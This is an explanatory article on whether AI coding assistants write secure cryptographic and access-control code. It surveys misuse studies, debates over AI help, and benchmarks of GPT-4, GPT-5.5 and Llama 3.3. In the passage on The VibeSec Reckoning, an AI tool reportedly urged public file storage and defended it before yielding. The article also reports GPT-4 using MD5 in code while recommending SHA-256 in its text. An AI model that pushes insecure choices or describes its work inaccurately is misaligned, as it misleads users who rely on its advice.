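# The security of cryptographic and safety code written with AI assistants

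## What security code has to guarantee

Security code is the part of a program meant to protect something, for example by encrypting messages, storing passwords, checking identities or deciding which user may open which record. Developers have written it for decades, often by calling libraries that specialists maintain. In the 2020s they began to ask for it from AI assistants, which are language models that suggest or write code on request, in an editor or a chat. People who cannot program now do the same. Anyone can see whether the code they get back runs, but it is much harder to see whether it protects anything.

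Ordinary software contains a good deal of security code. In *Security Is More Than a Library Call*, Hermann, Peldszus and Berger (2026) went through 2.1 million lines in nine large Java systems and marked every line that served a security purpose. Their share averaged 11%, ranging from 0.34% in a data platform to nearly half in the server for the messaging app Signal.

The guarantee of security code is what it is supposed to ensure against an adversary. A messaging app might guarantee that nobody outside the conversation can read a message, or that nobody can alter one unnoticed. Code is functional if it runs and does its visible task, whether or not it is secure. A program can be fully functional and provide no guarantee at all, because a guarantee concerns inputs and people that ordinary use doesn't involve.

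### Why working code can be insecure

Encryption shows the gap most exactly, since cryptographers have written both requirements down. Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, give them in their standard form. Write E_K(M) for the encryption of a message M under a key K, and D_K for decryption with the same key. Correctness is an equation:

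D_K(E_K(M)) = M

Encryption code has to guarantee that decrypting an encrypted message returns the original. It also has to be secure, which is defined by a game. At the start, a hidden coin flip determines whether the system will always encrypt the first message of a pair or always the second. An adversary who lacks the key then submits many pairs of equal-length messages, receives one ciphertext for each pair, and guesses the result of the coin flip. The encryption is secure if no adversary can do noticeably better than chance.

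A scheme that always turns a given message into the same ciphertext can satisfy the equation for every message, but an adversary can still win the game by recognising a repeated message. A developer who encrypts a file, decrypts it and compares the result with the original is therefore testing the equation, but not whether an adversary can win the game.

Schneier (1997) wrote in *Why Cryptography Is Harder Than It Looks* that "functionality does not equal quality". If a word processor prints, its print function works, but a safe that opens to the right combination may still be easy to crack. Schneier held that no amount of ordinary trial use reveals a security flaw. This slightly overstates the problem, because a tester can play the adversary, for instance by changing one byte of a ciphertext and checking that decryption then fails. But somebody has to think of the attack first, and the test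 covers only that attack.

### The building blocks and how each one fails

Encryption turns readable data into ciphertext that only someone with the key can decrypt. The key is a secret random value, and because the algorithms are public, the protection depends entirely on it. The usual mistake is to write the key into the program, where anyone with a copy of the program can find it. Egele and colleagues found constant keys in 3,644 Android apps. One was a game with at least 50 million installations, and the researchers could use its key to read the traffic between the game and its servers. Another 1,629 apps gave the random number generator a constant starting value, which makes its output predictable, so any key drawn from it gives no protection.

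Standard ciphers such as AES work on short blocks of fixed length, so a longer message needs a rule, known as a mode, for handling its blocks. The most common mistake Egele and colleagues found was the use of ECB, a mode that encrypts each block separately. Identical blocks of text become identical blocks of ciphertext, so patterns in the data survive encryption. In 5,656 of the 7,656 apps in the study that used ECB, the developer had named only a cipher, such as AES, and the Android library had used ECB by default.

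Safer modes take an extra input so that the same message encrypts differently each time. In most modern designs this input is a nonce, a value that must never repeat under one key. Older modes use an initialization vector, which must also be unpredictable. Developers defeat both by hard-coding a constant, as 1,932 of the apps did with the initialization vector. The damage from a repeat depends on the algorithm. A specification from the IRTF, the research arm of the body that sets internet standards, describes nonce reuse as catastrophic for AES-GCM, the most widely used algorithm of the modern type. A test that encrypts and decrypts a single message cannot find the error, because the error is the reuse of a value across messages.

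Authenticated encryption hides a message and also protects it from undetected change, which encryption alone does not do. *An Interface and Algorithms for Authenticated Encryption* (McGrew, 2008) defines a decryption step that returns either the original text or, when the data are not authentic, a special symbol FAIL. According to *Properties of Authenticated Encryption with Associated Data (AEAD) Algorithms* (Bozhko), the guarantee is that an active adversary can neither learn the text nor change the ciphertext undetected, so long as nonces do not repeat. The typical mistake is to leave out authentication and assume that encrypted data cannot change unnoticed. Developers had some excuse for this in 2013, when the Android documentation did not mention authenticated encryption, as Egele and colleagues noted.

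A digital signature lets anyone check who issued a piece of data and that nobody has altered it since. The signer creates it with a private key, and everyone else checks it with the matching public key. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a function of a few lines that selects a signing algorithm, loads a private key, passes in the data and returns without calling the operation that produces the signature. The function also has a key that is too short.

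The padlock in a web browser also depends on signatures. A certificate is a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain domain name. When a program connects to a server, it should check that a trusted authority signed the certificate and that the name in the certificate matches the intended server (hostname verification). If a developer switches off either check, often to silence an error during development, the program still connects to the real server but may also accept an impostor in between. German researchers found code that could allow this in 1,074 of 13,500 free Android apps, about 8%, as Claburn reported in *Popular Android Apps Vulnerable* (2012).

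Access control covers logging in and the rules on what each user may then do. Unlike everything above, most of it cannot come from a library. Traccar, one of the nine systems that Hermann and colleagues studied, tracks vehicles by satellite and lets each user see only the devices linked to that user's account. Only Traccar's developers can write that rule, and they have to apply it everywhere the program gives out a position. If they left the check out of one page, owners would still see the right vehicles there, but anyone else who requested a vehicle's position would see it too. A missing check like this is the typical access control failure, and a program has many places where one can occur. Access control was the largest category of security code in the nine systems, averaging 6.8% of all code against 3.3% for cryptography, and it appeared in 14% of the files. Outside libraries provided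 44% of the distinct cryptographic functions but only about 22% of those for access control. Most of the large studies of insecure code still concern cryptography, probably because a rule such as "do not use ECB" holds for every program and a machine can check it.

### Two ways to store a password

Password storage is a clear example of how two programs can behave alike but differ in how well they protect users. A well-designed server stores the output of a hash function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, instead of the password itself. At each login, the server hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file of hashes can recover the passwords only by guessing, which means hashing candidate passwords and looking for matches.

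Suppose two users, Ana and Ben, choose the same password. One server stores a plain hash of it, computed with SHA-256, a standard function that programmers use for many purposes because it is fast. Another server uses PBKDF2, a function that repeats a hash many times, and gives each user a salt, a random value that goes into the calculation with the password. The salt is not secret, and the server stores it beside the result. *Best practices for password hashing and storage* (Whited, 2026), a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, sets a minimum of 600,000 repetitions and suggests that a delay of about a quarter of a second per login may be acceptable. Suppose also that 600,000 repetitions take a quarter of a second and that a thief's machine is no faster than the server.

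| | Plain SHA-256 | PBKDF2, 600,000 iterations, one salt per user |
|---|---|---|
| Login with the right password | succeeds | succeeds |
| Login with a wrong password | fails | fails |
| Stored values for Ana and Ben | identical | different |
| Hash calculations per guess | 1 | 600,000 |
| A million guesses at one account | 0.4 seconds | 2.9 days |
| A million guesses at each of 1,000 accounts | 0.4 seconds | 7.9 years |

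The first two rows are the login test, which both servers pass. The other rows depend on the iteration count and the salt. With n iterations, each guess takes n times as much computation for both the server and the thief, but the server does this only once per login, while the thief does it for every guess. The salt accounts for the last row. Without it, a thief can compare one hash of a candidate password with all 1,000 stored values at once, and can even compute the hashes in advance. With a separate salt for each user, the thief has to hash every candidate again for each account. A real thief would have faster hardware, which shortens all the times but doesn't change the ratio between the columns.

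The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, require both measures and give the same reasons: the cost factor makes each guess take more computation, and the salt keeps accounts from sharing a stored hash. Whited rules out fast functions such as SHA-256 for this purpose, although they are cryptographically sound, and prefers Argon2, a newer function that also uses a lot of memory for each guess.

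The same calculation is also used for key derivation, which turns a password into an encryption key, and the typical mistakes are the same. Egele and colleagues found 1,574 apps that used one constant salt for everybody and 1,636 that used fewer than 1,000 iterations, the minimum that the relevant standard recommended at the time. Whited's draft now calls for 600,000, so code that a model or a person copies from an old example can use too few iterations today even if the example was correct when it was written.

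### How researchers find and count the mistakes

Most of the failures above are security API misuse. An API is the set of functions that a library offers to other programs, and misuse means calling a security library in a way that compiles and runs but loses the security guarantee. Wickert and colleagues stress that a misuse may not even raise an error. Their examples include a bad parameter, an incomplete sequence of calls, and a secure operation given an insecure key.

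Researchers classify software flaws using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public numbered list of flaw types. CWE-321 is the use of a hard-coded cryptographic key, CWE-295 is improper certificate validation, and CWE-862 is missing authorization. A CWE number identifies the type of flaw, not how much harm a particular instance can do.

Researchers look for such flaws in thousands of programs using static analysis, which inspects code automatically without running it. CryptoLint, which Egele and colleagues built, starts from each call to a cryptographic function and works backwards to collect every instruction that could have affected the key. If these instructions depend only on constants, the key is a constant and the tool reports it. CogniCrypt, the analyser that Wickert and colleagues used, contains descriptions of every secure way to call a library and reports any use that doesn't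 match one.

Static analysis reports of misuse need careful interpretation, because the same hash function can protect a password or merely help detect whether a file has changed, and the code often looks alike. Wickert and colleagues examined 157 reported misuses by hand and found that a quarter of those involving Java's main hashing class had nothing to do with security. Static analysis also misses flaws, especially in access control rules.

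### The record before AI

Egele and colleagues downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's store between May and July 2012 and kept those that used cryptography beyond what a few common libraries did for them. Their tool, CryptoLint, could analyse 11,748 of these. Of those, 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of six rules, which forbid ECB mode, low iteration counts, and constant keys, initialization vectors, salts and random-number seeds. More apps broke two rules than broke only one.

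The history of one open-source password manager suggests how developers can write insecure code even when they are trying to make it secure. Its first versions used ECB mode and put two random bytes in front of each password, which disguised only the first block. The developer later switched to a better mode but hard-coded the initialization vector. A third design generated the vector randomly, but with the ordinary random number generator instead of the cryptographic one. These changes took two years, and the app could have kept working for its users throughout.

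The 88% figure is based on broken rules, and not every broken rule is exploitable. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* describes a later project in which researchers took apart 28 flagged apps by hand and found 14 vulnerable, some only to an attacker who already had deeper access to the phone. App size also affects the figure. *Detecting Misuse of Security APIs* (2023), a systematic review, defines the misuse rate as the share of programs with at least one misuse. By that measure, a large app will tend to do worse than a twenty-line function, even if the same person wrote both, because it has more places for a mistake. The 88% should therefore not be compared directly with a misuse rate for short programs from an AI assistant.

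With those reservations, the result has held up. Wickert and colleagues analysed Java projects on GitHub that company employees mainly develop or guide. Of the 210 that used cryptography, 185 had a misuse, again 88%, and the researchers rated 43% of the individual misuses as severe under their threat model. *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* (2021) cites four earlier studies of Java and Android programs with rates from 85% to nearly 100%, and one of device firmware in C and C++ with a rate of only 24%. The systematic review found rates for Android apps between 25% and 100%, and attributed the spread partly to differences in which misuses each study looked for and how. The exact percentage therefore means little, but misuse was common in all these studies. In *From base cases to backdoors* (2025), Olaiya and Nadkarni still found highly unusual misuses in a sample from 140,431 cryptographic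 calls in 20,508 Android apps.

Language models learn programming from public code of this kind. They are first trained to predict how existing text continues, which favours whatever programmers usually write. If most public examples name AES and leave the mode to the default, this training pushes a model towards doing the same. People have already spread errors in a similar way, by copying public code. *CRYLOGGER* (2020) cites a study in which more than 15% of the apps in Google's store contained security code taken directly from Stack Overflow, a forum where programmers answer each other's questions, and about 98% of those apps had at least one misuse.

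Only measurement can show whether models repeat these errors, and how often. Public text also contains correct code and many warnings against ECB, and AI companies train their models further after the first stage. But if that further training scores code by running functional tests, it doesn't favor a salted, slow password hash over a plain one, because both pass.

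## Three views of AI help with security code

Researchers, testing companies and working programmers have tried AI assistants on security code and reached three different conclusions. The harm view is that assistants lead programmers to write insecure code more often and to be more confident in it. The experience view is that people make the same mistakes without an assistant, and that the programmer's experience affects the code's security more than the assistant does. The optimistic view is that assistants write secure code when someone asks for it and checks it properly, and that they may eventually write it better than most developers.

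### The harm view

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 people, most of them students, a series of security tasks. They concluded that participants with an assistant wrote less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure.

Their explanation is that an assistant changes how people work. Someone who writes encryption code by hand has to look up a library, and may read there that it is unsafe or needs a further step. Someone who already has working code has less reason to look, and the assistant in the study often chose libraries whose documentation warned against using them. The work also shifts from writing code to testing it, which is a problem for people who don't know how to test for security flaws. One participant, unsure what kind of key the task required, put off testing and said "I'll trust my AI for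 now". Some participants also pasted the assistant's last answer into their next request, which can carry a flaw into the next answer.

This argument depends as much on users' confidence as on the number of flaws in their code. People who feel sure of their code have no reason to ask a colleague about it or run a scanner, as they might if they had doubts. Perry and colleagues fear that assistants give inexperienced users "a false sense of security".

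Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) argues that AI models produce vulnerable code about as often as before but now write much more code, and reviewers cannot keep up. Veracode sells tools that find flaws in code, and it regularly tests new models. About 44% of its coding tasks produced a known kind of vulnerability, almost the same share as in its first report. Meanwhile, AI had come to write roughly half of the code in organisations that use it. Generated code also compiles, runs and looks clean, which encourages people to trust it.

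Jens Wessling, the company's technology chief, cited vibe coding as a further reason in Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025). Vibe coding means building software by prompting and judging the result mainly by running it. People who work this way can get the program they want without stating any security requirement, so they leave the security decisions to the model.

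The scale argument combines two claims that a little algebra can separate. Suppose developers ship N pieces of security code, AI writes a share a of them, and the flaw rate is p for AI and q for people. The number of flawed pieces is

N × (a·p + (1 − a)·q)

If N stays fixed, a larger share for AI adds flaws only when p is greater than q. If assistants let people ship twice as much code, N doubles and so does the number of flaws, even when p and q are equal. A flat failure rate is therefore a good reason to expect more flaws in total as the volume of code grows. It doesn't show that a model is worse than the person it replaces, because Veracode tested only models.

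Neither Perry and colleagues nor Veracode wants developers to stop using AI assistants. Perry and colleagues propose safer library defaults, warnings inside the editor, and static analysis to remove insecure examples from training data. In Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), co-founder Chris Wysopal advises developers to treat generated code like any other unreviewed code: "scan it, fix it, and never ship it blind". The advice is sensible, but Veracode has a commercial interest in it because it sells a code scanner.

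The harm view may also become outdated quickly. Schneier (2024), in *Code Written with AI Assistants Is Less Secure*, reported Perry and colleagues' finding but limited it to "today's programmers using today's AI assistants". The assistant that Perry and colleagues tested ran on an OpenAI model that predates ChatGPT.

### The experience view

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, object to judging assistants by a model's raw output, which they call autopilot mode, because developers accept some suggestions, edit others and reject the rest. Some will accept a flawed suggestion without thinking, but others will take only the sound ones and use the time they save to fix bugs elsewhere. Measuring which effect is larger requires a trial with real programmers, including a control group that does the same task without an assistant. In their trial with students, the assisted group's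 rate of critical security bugs was at most 10% above the control group's, and the assisted students had written most of their bugs themselves.

Sandoval (2026), in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?*, still defends this argument but acknowledges its limits. The students wrote in C, where everyone makes so many errors that the errors could hide a difference between the groups. Code that is no worse than the control group's isn't necessarily safe, and Sandoval accepts that the result could reverse for the code behind a website. The task was to program a shopping list, where the typical bugs are memory errors, so the results apply only indirectly to encryption or access control.

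In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) asked 159 developers to build a small web application with registration and login, with or without Google's assistant Gemini. They found no significant difference in security between the groups, but people with more programming experience wrote more secure code. Participants' comments suggest this was because experienced developers treated Gemini's code as a starting point and checked it against what they knew. Jost and colleagues therefore warn companies against using assistants as a substitute for expertise, and add that companies that replace junior developers with AI will eventually run short of experienced ones.

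The high misuse rates from before AI support the claim that people make these mistakes unaided. The stronger claim that experience decides the outcome is harder to defend. All the factors that Jost and colleagues measured explained only a small part of the variation in security, and participants with security experience did no better than the rest, which the researchers suspect was due to overconfidence. They also acknowledge that a study of this size can miss a modest effect, so the assistant may have done some harm or some good even though they found no significant difference.

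### The optimistic view

Kenton Varda, an engineer at the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, came to this view as a sceptic. In early 2025 Varda used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write a library for OAuth, a standard that lets people give an application access to an account without sharing their password. Varda expected to laugh at terrible code. According to Cloudflare's (2025) notes on the library, Claude wrote most of it, and the engineers made most of their corrections by prompting it again. Varda stresses that this was not vibe coding, and security experts who already knew the relevant standards checked every line against them.

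In a comment that the blogger Willison (2025) reproduced, Varda called the library "a pretty ideal use case" for AI because it implements a well-known standard with a clear specification. Varda estimated that writing it by hand would have taken weeks or months, but had found that AI saved little time on Cloudflare's runtime software.

Ory, a vendor in the same field, disputed the result in *Cloudflare, please don't vibe code your own crypto*. It argues that fundamental design flaws remained in the library even though some of the industry's best security experts had vetted it. Ory also argues that reviewing generated code is hard, because experts have to build a detailed understanding of code that may change significantly after the next prompt. If this is right, it weakens the case for relying on review. But nobody knows how many flaws the same engineers would have left in a library they wrote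 by hand.

Other optimists point to how poor human code already is. Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), spoke at a security conference in March 2026 about "manually produced software that is consistently vulnerable". According to The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*, Horne called the chance to replace it a huge opportunity, provided that companies design and train their AI tools from the outset not to introduce flaws. This is plausible partly because a company that trains a model to avoid ECB mode improves the code of everyone who uses the model, not just one developer's. It is still a hope about future tools, and in a post published with the speech, the NCSC said that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce" to make vibe coding safer.

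Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, goes further. In SC Media's *Expert says AI could make cybersecurity teams obsolete*, she predicts that AI could repair so much flawed code that breaches become uncommon, again provided people build and govern the AI securely. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, considers the ability to repair code closely related to the ability to write it. If so, progress in fixing old flaws is some evidence that models will also write fewer new ones.

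### The questions that divide them

The three views disagree partly because they concern different people. Perry and colleagues worry most about inexperienced users, Jost and colleagues studied developers who averaged six or seven years' experience, and specialists reviewed Varda's library. Each view could be right about its own group. The rest of the disagreement depends on six questions.

**How often do models make security errors, and is the rate falling?** Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, wrote that models were improving rapidly in every measurable dimension. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) reported that the security of AI-generated code had barely changed. A high and steady error rate would support the harm view, and a steep fall would support the optimistic one. The error rate matters less on the experience view, because a competent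 developer filters the model's suggestions.

People disagree about what AI-assisted code should be compared with. Veracode tested raw models without asking for secure code, and without the tools or human review that a company might add. Sandoval and colleagues would compare similar programmers with and without an assistant. Equal results would support the experience view, and worse results with an assistant would support the harm view. Optimists would rather compare a careful process like Cloudflare's with ordinary professional work. None of these comparisons suits people who could not have written the program without AI. The Record describes developers who used AI to build replacements for paid online services within hours. Their alternative was a product whose vendor handled security. Comparing their code with that product could favour the harm view even if assistants make no difference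 to the security of the average programmer's code.

**Can non-experts judge the result?** One participant who used Gemini trusted its code but admitted to being "not knowledgeable enough about security implementations" to know whether it was insecure. Professionals may not do much better. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes a "developer-awareness problem" among professional developers. Although they knew the researchers would assess security, few considered it when they used the assistant. On both the harm view and the experience view, non-experts will judge badly, but the two views differ on whether an assistant makes people's judgement worse. If non-experts judged well, the optimistic view would extend to people without a security team.

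**Is a security instruction enough?** A security instruction is an explicit request for secure code. If a single general sentence worked, most of Wessling's worry would disappear, and the optimistic view would have an easy remedy. If the instruction worked only when it named the particular danger, that would support the experience view, since the user would have to know the danger first. If even precise instructions often failed, that would support the harm view. Koul, Moss and colleagues (2026) argue in *The VibeSec Reckoning* that a model can misunderstand or ignore an instruction. At their consultancy, Thoughtworks, an AI tool recommended making a company's file storage public and, when challenged, answered that every company does it. It offered a secure alternative only after a firm refusal.

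**Do checks catch the remaining errors?** Koul and colleagues want automatic checks that block unsafe code before release, whatever the model or the user intended. AI can also do some of the checking. The speaker in PyCon DE's *Honey, I vibe coded some crypto* asked an AI tool to analyse insecure vibe-coded cryptography, and it found several vulnerabilities. Valsorda, in *Claude Code Can Debug Low-level Cryptography*, reports that Claude tracked down a bug in a new implementation of a signature algorithm. Willison, in a piece with the same title, points out that Valsorda does not use Claude's fixes directly and so does not need to trust them. However, the bug made the program reject valid signatures, so an ordinary test had already exposed it. Flaws that pass every functional test are harder to catch, and the optimistic view depends on checks that catch nearly all of them. Evidence that the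 checks work only for specialists would favour the experience view, while evidence that flaws pass unnoticed or reviewers fall behind would favour the harm view.

A flaw in a draft that nobody ships does no harm, so the number of flaws in released software matters more than any test score. If AI-assisted programs turned out to have a higher number of serious flaws than comparable programs written without AI, the harm view would be right on this measure. Similar numbers would favour the experience view, and fewer flaws would favour the optimistic view. A rising total would be weak evidence by itself, because people may be shipping more code or finding more of the old flaws. Flaws are also hard to attribute to AI, because there is rarely a record of which lines in a finished program a model wrote, or how carefully anyone read them.

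## How often models misuse cryptographic libraries

In *An Investigation into Misuse of Java Security APIs by Large Language Models*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure on a large scale how often models misuse security libraries. They wrote 48 short Java programming tasks, three for each of 16 security functions, such as encrypting data or checking a server's certificate. They adapted 30 of these from experiments with human programmers. A typical task reads "Develop a Java program to derive cryptographic keys from a user's password." They did not mention secure coding in any task because they wanted to imitate ordinary developers, who often overlook it.

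In September 2023, the researchers sent each task 30 times to GPT-4, then the newest model behind ChatGPT. The 1,440 responses contained 1,057 programs that compiled, and 946 of these used the library that the task called for. The researchers checked these by hand, with help from CryptoGuard, a static analysis tool for Java cryptography. They found at least one misuse in 68.3% of them, including every program for 23 of the tasks.

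Egele and colleagues had found many of the same mistakes in Android apps a decade earlier. All 89 programs that used symmetric encryption had at least one misuse, and 86 of them used ECB mode. All 59 programs that stored a key or other secret in a password-protected file had the password written into the code. All 76 programs that opened a secure connection left out hostname verification. GPT-4 did much better on programs that generated random numbers, with a misuse rate of about 3%, and on those that used hashing, with 19%.

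Mousavi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 learned these misuses from public code. All 20 types of misuse they found are common in human projects, and *An Empirical Security Evaluation of LLM-Generated Cryptographic Rust Code* (2026) reports that models repeat familiar human mistakes in Rust too. Mousavi and colleagues also note that GPT-4's misuse rate with Java's main cryptographic library, 62%, is close to the 64% that an earlier study found in Java projects on GitHub. This comparison is weaker evidence, because the 64% is a share of individual uses of the library and the 62% is a share of whole programs. GPT-4's mistakes did not always come from a lack of knowledge, since in some responses it used MD5, a broken hash function, in the code but recommended the stronger SHA-256 in the accompanying text.

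### The same tasks with newer models

GPT-4 is long out of date. Lu, Spero and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieved Evidence to Security Outcomes*, repeated part of the test with an April 2026 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and with Llama 3.3, an older model from Meta that anyone can download. They kept the 12 functions that Java's own standard libraries provide, nine for cryptography and three for secure connections. Each function has three task wordings, and the researchers collected 30 programs per wording from each model under 11 conditions. In one condition the model received only the task and some formatting rules. The other ten added a security instruction or reference material. In total this makes

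12 functions × 3 wordings × 30 samples × 11 conditions × 2 models = 23,760 programs

Lu and colleagues call a program valid if it compiles and uses the library that the task calls for. They then look for 13 types of misuse from Mousavi and colleagues' list. If N is the number of attempts, V the number of valid programs and M the number of valid programs with at least one detected misuse, their three measures are

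validity = V / N

misuse rate = M / V

joint yield = (V − M) / N

When GPT-5.5 received only the task, it made 1,080 attempts. Of these, 1,019 were valid, and 373 of the valid programs had a misuse:

validity = 1,019 / 1,080 = 94.4%

misuse rate = 373 / 1,019 = 36.6%

joint yield = (1,019 − 373) / 1,080 = 59.8%

The misuse rate alone can be misleading because it counts only valid programs. If a model often fails to produce one on the hardest tasks, its misuse rate looks better. The joint yield is the share of all attempts that produce a valid program with no detected misuse, which is what a user would want to know.

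Mousavi and colleagues published counts for each task, so the same measures can be calculated for GPT-4 on the same 36 wordings.

| Task only | Validity | Misuse rate | Joint yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 81.5% | 65.9% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.3 | 90.1% | 58.5% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026) | 94.4% | 36.6% | 59.8% |

The comparison is rough, because different people reviewed the programs and Lu and colleagues repaired small errors, such as a missing import, before compiling. Still, the misuse rate for OpenAI's models fell by nearly half in under three years and the joint yield doubled, so the optimists are right that models are improving on this benchmark. But more than a third of GPT-5.5's valid programs still contained a well-known mistake, and these were short programs with a single security function each.

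### Which tasks go wrong

Misuse rates varied widely between tasks. GPT-5.5 made no detected mistakes in asymmetric encryption (which uses a public and a private key), digital signatures or random number generation. Its main problems were in key derivation, key storage and secure sockets, which are the connections a program opens to a server. Llama 3.3 also made no detected mistakes in asymmetric encryption or signatures, but there was a misuse in every valid program it wrote for six other functions, including ordinary encryption with one key, key derivation and all three secure-connection tasks.

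Lu and colleagues attribute the pattern to security requirements that the tasks leave unstated. A request to derive a key from a password, for example, leaves out that the salt should be random, the iteration count high and the password kept out of the code. A request for a secure socket similarly omits hostname verification. In their view, the model has usually learned the library but doesn't fill in every security requirement missing from the request.

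The clean results fit this account fairly well. Asymmetric encryption and signatures also leave choices unstated, but fewer. GPT-4 had misuse rates of 24% and 55% on these two functions, and the only mistake Mousavi and colleagues recorded was a key that was too short. A model can avoid that mistake everywhere by setting a larger key size, while key derivation needs several correct decisions in the same program.

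Unstated requirements don't explain all the failures, however. The tasks on hostname verification and certificate validation ask for the check by name, and Llama 3.3 still got it wrong in every valid program. One possible reason is that Java already validates certificates by default, so a model asked to implement validation may replace a working check with its own. In 2023 GPT-4 often wrote empty methods, which accept every certificate. Only 68.9% of GPT-5.5's attempts at hostname verification and 64.4% of its attempts at certificate validation were valid programs.

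The instructions may also have caused some of the misuse. Lu and colleagues asked for one self-contained class with a main function to test it. The easiest way to give such a program a password or key is to write it into the code as a constant. A careful developer would replace the constant before using the program, but the thousands of Android apps with constant keys suggest that many developers don't. It is therefore reasonable to count these constants as misuse.

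Because the results vary so much by task, the average depends heavily on which tasks the benchmark contains. If the 12 functions have roughly equal weight, replacing one on which a model always fails with one on which it never fails lowers the model's misuse rate by about eight percentage points. For the same reason, we learn much less from 30 answers to one prompt than from answers to 30 different tasks. Lu and colleagues allowed for this in their margins of error by resampling whole functions and wordings 10,000 times, always keeping the 30 answers to each wording together.

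### What happens when the prompt includes guidance

The simplest addition was an instruction to act as a senior software engineer, "always produce secure, modern code using the standard APIs" and avoid outdated algorithms. This lowered GPT-5.5's misuse rate by 18.9 percentage points, to 17.7%. Llama 3.3's rate fell by only 5.2 points, and the reduction was less stable across tasks. Since the instruction contains no technical details, GPT-5.5 must already have been able to produce many of the safer calls that it had failed to use. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) supports this conclusion, reporting improvements of 5 to 15 points from adjusting models' internal activations without retraining them.

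Most of the other conditions used retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the prompt. Lu and colleagues built a collection of 2,954 passages. Nearly all came from the official Java documentation and developer guides, but the collection also included seven passages of general security guidance, 20 complete code examples and 13 short descriptions of misuse patterns. For each task, the search returned five passages. Of the four search methods, BM25 matches words. The other three, from Jina AI, Alibaba (its Qwen model) and OpenAI, use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. In another condition, a researcher picked the passages by hand. The last four conditions restricted the Qwen search to a single type of source.

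| Added to the task | Misuse rate, Llama 3.3 | Misuse rate, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.5% | 36.6% |
| Security instruction | 53.3% | 17.7% |
| Word search (BM25) | 50.6% | 13.2% |
| Embedding search, Jina | 25.8% | 5.6% |
| Embedding search, Qwen | 27.8% | 14.2% |
| Embedding search, OpenAI | 29.5% | 7.4% |
| Passages picked by hand | 21.5% | 9.1% |
| Library documentation only | 45.7% | 23.1% |
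| Developer guides only | 39.4% | 14.0% |
| Code examples only | 21.4% | 10.5% |
| Misuse patterns only | 29.5% | 0.0% |

All three embedding searches reduced misuse substantially in both models. For GPT-5.5, the Jina search gave the lowest misuse rate of any search over the full collection, 5.6%, while the OpenAI search gave the highest joint yield of that group, 91.4%. The Jina search led to less misuse than the OpenAI search even though it returned at least one of the hand-picked passages for fewer of the wordings, 86.1% against 91.7%. Lu and colleagues note that the Jina search returned the most varied mixture of sources.

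The type of source also seems to matter. For both models, code examples that show a complete secure program worked better than library documentation, which describes what each function accepts and returns. The models mostly know that information already. With Llama 3.3, documentation and developer guides also reduced the share of valid programs, so fewer than half of its attempts were both valid and free of detected misuse, compared with 76.7% with code examples. Most of the differences between source types are within the margins of error, and the sources also differed in size, so this is not a reliable ranking.

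In the last result in the table, GPT-5.5 received only misuse patterns and produced 1,016 valid programs, and the researchers found no misuse in them. Each pattern described one mistake, its consequences and how to avoid it. Lu and colleagues took the patterns from the same list of 13 mistakes that they used to grade the programs, so the model had seen the rules it was graded on. A program with some other flaw would have counted as clean. The result shows that GPT-5.5 can follow a short list of explicit rules, but it can't show how often the model makes mistakes that are not on the list, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge.

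Llama 3.3 received the same patterns, but 29.5% of its valid programs still contained a misuse, so giving a model the rules doesn't guarantee that it follows them. The common mistakes are well known, so a company could still include a list of such patterns in every request for cryptographic code. It would have to check that the programs still work, because 94.1% of GPT-5.5's programs were valid with the patterns, compared with 100% with the Qwen search over the full collection.

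The 5.6% figure has a milder version of the same problem, because the full collection included the misuse patterns, which made up 13.9% of the passages that the Jina search returned. The condition with only code examples is a fairer test. Those examples came from official samples and tutorials not written for this benchmark, although the researchers had removed any with known misuse. In that condition, GPT-5.5's misuse rate fell from 36.6% to 10.5%.

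### What the test leaves out

Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 without reasoning, the text that many recent models produce to work through a problem before they answer. Reasoning might help a model notice a missing salt or an unchecked hostname. Each program was also written in one attempt, without feedback. A coding agent would compile, run and revise its program, which should at least raise validity, but it would probably need a security-checking tool to reduce misuse as well.

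The first author alone reviewed all of the roughly 20,000 valid programs without seeing CryptoGuard's findings, then compared the two sets of results and rechecked every disagreement. This procedure is sensible, but without a second reviewer nobody can tell how consistent the judgements were.

The list of 13 mistakes is also lenient by current standards. Mousavi and colleagues counted key derivation iterations as too few only if there were under 1,000, far below what Whited's draft now requires for password storage. More importantly, the list doesn't include missing authentication, so a program could leave changes to the ciphertext undetected and still count as free of misuse. GPT-5.5's failure rate without guidance is therefore probably higher than 36.6% by current standards, unless the researchers were much too strict elsewhere.

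### A benchmark with a longer list of mistakes

*CIPHER* (Manolov, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter standard. The benchmark has 150 cryptographic tasks in Python, each with three prompts that differ only in their wording about security. The neutral prompt asks for production-ready code. The secure prompt spells out good practice and forbids known mistakes. The insecure prompt asks for the kind of bad shortcut that developers do request, such as disabling certificate validation for compatibility. Seven models answered each of the 450 prompts five times, producing 2,250 programs per model and 15,750 in all.

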